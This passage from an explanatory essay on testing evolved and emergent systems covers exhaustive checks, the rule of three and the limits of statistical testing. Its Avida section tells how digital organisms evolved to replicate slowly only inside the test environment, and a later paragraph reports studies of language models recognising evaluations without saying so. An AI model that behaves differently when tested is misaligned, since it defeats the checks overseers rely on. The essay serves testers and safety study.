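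An expert can supply knowledge that all of these tests lack, like the one who rejected the geological layouts on sight. But experts can also be wrong about what is possible. In the 1990s, professional designers told Peter Bentley that a computer could not invent even something as simple as a table. According to Lehman and colleagues, Bentley's program evolved several working designs, and one of the tables remained in use for nearly two decades. An expert's objection is therefore most useful when it names a requirement that the result breaks. If the objection is only that nobody would build it like that, it is a reason to look further, but not to reject the design.

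After these steps, the tester can release a few copies where a failure would do little harm, and more if nothing goes wrong. A small release can miss a rare harm. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* discusses side effects that come to light only after a drug is on sale. A harm that strikes one user in 10,000 has about a 3% chance of appearing among 300 users, but 95% among 30,000. The last of the four questions about unplanned results is whether somebody is looking for such a failure and can withdraw the product, because staged release limits the damage only if both are true.

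### The multiplexer program that looked too small

Hodjat's multiplexer program seemed to have too few rules, but that suspicion was wrong. Hodjat was testing EC-star, a platform that spreads an evolutionary search over many computers. *Multiplexer 3-8 Problem*, an exercise for users of the evolutionary software library DEAP, describes a version of the problem with 11 inputs, each 0 or 1. Three of them form a binary number from 0 to 7, which selects one of the other eight. The program must output the selected input's value.

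Suppose a program must output the value, 0 or 1, of whichever of eight inputs is selected. If its rules must work in any order, it needs 16, one for each input and value. If it stops at the first rule that applies, nine are enough. Eight rules output 1 when the selected input is 1, and a final rule outputs 0 in all other cases. A tester who expected 16 rules would reasonably suspect that a program with nine passed only because of a flaw in the test.

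Eleven inputs have 2<sup>11</sup>, or 2,048, combinations, so a computer can try them all in an instant. Hodjat's team tried every case on their own program and found no errors. A complete check rules out an exploit, provided that the checker has the right answers and the program is tested on the same software it will run on in use. For example, the nine rules above would always give 0 on software that tried the final rule first.

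Few systems allow such a check. A multiplexer with 20 inputs has about a million combinations, which are easy to test. One with 70 inputs has about 1.2 × 10<sup>21</sup>, and testing them all at a million per second would take about 37 million years. One test per combination is enough for a multiplexer because it has no memory, but a robot's response can depend on what happened earlier. A robot with eight sensors that each give one of ten readings has 100 million possible inputs at any moment and 10<sup>24</sup> possible sequences of three inputs. For most of these sequences, nobody could say in advance how the robot should respond.

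### Ofria's organisms and the test they evolved to pass

A system may behave differently on inputs that a tester cannot try. Charles Ofria met an extreme case in Avida, whose self-copying programs he and his colleagues call digital organisms. Organisms that perform certain calculations on the numbers they receive run faster and so replicate sooner.

Ofria wanted to study how organisms evolve to withstand harmful mutations, without the effect of faster replication. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused and measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant replicated faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Replication rates should then have stopped improving, and at first they did, but later they began to rise.

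The test environment always supplied the same numbers. Some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those numbers, so the filter recorded them as slow and let them live. They replicated quickly when they received ordinary numbers. The organisms didn't need to understand that they were being tested. The filter deleted every mutant that replicated quickly in the test, so any fast mutant that happened to stop replicating there had an advantage.

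Ofria next drew the test numbers at random from the same distribution as the ordinary ones. This helped, but replication rates still rose. The organisms now performed the calculations that sped them up only some of the time, and a fast organism could pass simply by not performing them during the test. If an organism shows such a trait with probability p on each occasion, its chance of passing k independent tests is

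(1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

| Chance of showing the trait on each occasion | Passes 1 test | Passes 10 tests | Passes 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.1% | almost never |
| 10% | 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Ten tests would catch nearly every organism that showed the trait half the time. But selection can change p. Suppose, as a simplification, that the trait's benefit in ordinary life is proportional to p. An organism gains most when p(1 − p)<sup>k</sup> is largest, which happens at

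p = 1 / (k + 1)

The best strategy is to show the trait half the time when there is one test, and one time in ten when there are nine. Extra tests make the trait rarer and less rewarding, but selection still favours it. The system also tested an organism only when a mutation occurred, so one that passed could leave exact copies that were never tested.

Ofria told Discover (2005) that he could not get the organisms to stop adapting. Lehman and colleagues report that he eventually solved this by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and deleting any organism that would otherwise have out-replicated its ancestors.

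This worked because Ofria now measured replication during the organisms' ordinary lives. An organism could replicate slowly in the separate environment without losing anything, but it could benefit from the trait in its ordinary life only by replicating faster, which the new filter detected. Even a trait that appeared half the time would raise a lineage's average replication rate. The method suits harms that build up gradually and that somebody can measure continuously, but it would not help with a robot that injures a person the first time it misbehaves.

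Avida's test environment differs from the organisms' normal conditions in other ways too. Ofria and Wilke point out that it does not properly reproduce resource shortages, and that it tests one organism at a time, which leaves out interactions with others. They still find that it works remarkably well in most circumstances.

Language models can also tell tests from ordinary use. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* that 24 of 37 open models did so better than chance. What a model writes unprompted is a poor guide to whether it has noticed a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures for two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests more often than Opus 4.5 when asked afterwards (45.5% against 12.5%), but mentioned them less often unprompted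 (2.3% against 11.0%).

### What 300 clean trials show

The formula for passing repeated tests also gives a limit on how often an ordinary system fails. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. To find the highest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean record, a tester can set this chance to 5%:

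(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

Under the statistical rule of three, the upper limit on the failure rate after 300 trials without a failure is 3/300, or 1%. If the true rate were 1% or more, 300 trials would produce no failures less than 5% of the time.

The result is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. If neither fails in 300 trials, a system that never fails and one that fails once in 500 get the same 1% limit. According to the work on drug safety signals, using the rule to assign a frequency to a side effect that nobody saw in the trials can make it look more common than it is.

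*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, suggests that when a trial reports no harm, reviewers ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, how many patients they studied and for how long. The same questions apply to machines. If the tester's checks catch only half of all failures, 300 clean trials support an upper limit of 2% on the failure rate, instead of 1%. Trials that last 200 seconds each cannot reveal a fault that needs an hour to develop.

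The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the conditions of use. Running a simulation 300 times with the same random numbers amounts to one trial. Three hundred clean trials of Thompson's circuit at its usual temperature would not establish a limit for a much warmer temperature. If a tester ran 290 trials in a warm room and 10 in a cold one, the limit for the cold room would come from those 10 alone. That limit would be about 26% by the exact formula, which is needed here because the approximation is poor for so few trials.

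Selection can make the calculation wrong in a less obvious way. Suppose a search produces 10,000 candidates that all fail 2% of the time, and keeps those that pass 300 trials. Each has a 0.23% chance of passing them all, so about 23 will have perfect records. The rule of three would put their failure rate below 1%, although it is 2%. In 300 fresh trials, every one of them would probably fail at least once, as long as the search does not use the new results to choose again. But fresh trials do not help if the candidates have evolved to behave differently in tests, as Ofria's organisms did. The tester then has to measure them in use, or remove whatever distinguishes a test from use.

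Even when all the assumptions hold, testing cannot practically demonstrate very low failure rates. To support a limit of one failure in a billion hours, a tester would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* concludes that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability of life-critical software because they would require far too much testing. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* likewise calls the levels of reliability that can be justified scientifically "relatively modest".

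### Whether a result has to be explained before it is trusted

Engineers disagree about what to do with a result that passes its tests but that nobody can explain. One example is Ronald and Sipper's imaginary litter robot, which works although its engineer cannot fully say how.

Ronald and Sipper argue that the only acceptable way to gain confidence in such a product is "an extremely rigorous testing regime". An office that needs a clean floor can measure cleanliness directly. Demanding a full explanation would also rule out useful technology. They note that commercial products already used neural networks to read printed text, although an observer could not fully explain how the networks classified new examples.

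An explanation can also be wrong. For example, researchers' account of how each Argentine ant responds to a trail turned out to be incorrect. An untested explanation is only a hypothesis, and it may make a tester overconfident.

The argument for understanding an unexpected result is that a clean test record covers only the conditions tested, whereas a correct explanation can show what will happen in others. Ronald and Sipper themselves concede that emergent methods lack the known limits of conventional engineering theory. Testing can find some of an emergent method's limits, but only where somebody thinks to test. Understanding also matters more as the acceptable failure rate falls, because no feasible number of trials could show that an aircraft's controls are safe enough.

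Engineers can make a result easier to understand by restricting the search in advance. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler argue that formal verification is practical only if designers plan for it, and that reliability analysis requires a system with few interacting components that affect one another in simple ways. Thompson's circuit is nearly the opposite of such a design, because its cells influenced one another without any connecting path.

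*EVOTER* (2022) evolves sets of rules that people can read. On problems in preventing heart failure and treating diabetes, the rules performed about as well as neural networks trained on the same data. In the diabetes problem, reading the rules also helped the researchers spot possible biases in the results. However, a person can read every rule and still fail to foresee what the rules do together, as with Langton's ant.

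How much explanation a tester needs depends on what the tests leave uncertain. Hodjat's team had tried every input to their multiplexer program, so they knew it was correct before they knew why. They learned from the explanation that the program depended on the order in which the software evaluated its rules. For the litter robot, 300 nights without blocking a fire exit would support a rate below one night in a hundred, which still allows three or four blocked exits a year. That might be acceptable for a wastebasket in a corridor but not for a fire exit. Instead of waiting for more nights of evidence, the engineer could add a simple, separate mechanism that keeps the robot away from the exit, then explain and test that mechanism rather than the whole robot.
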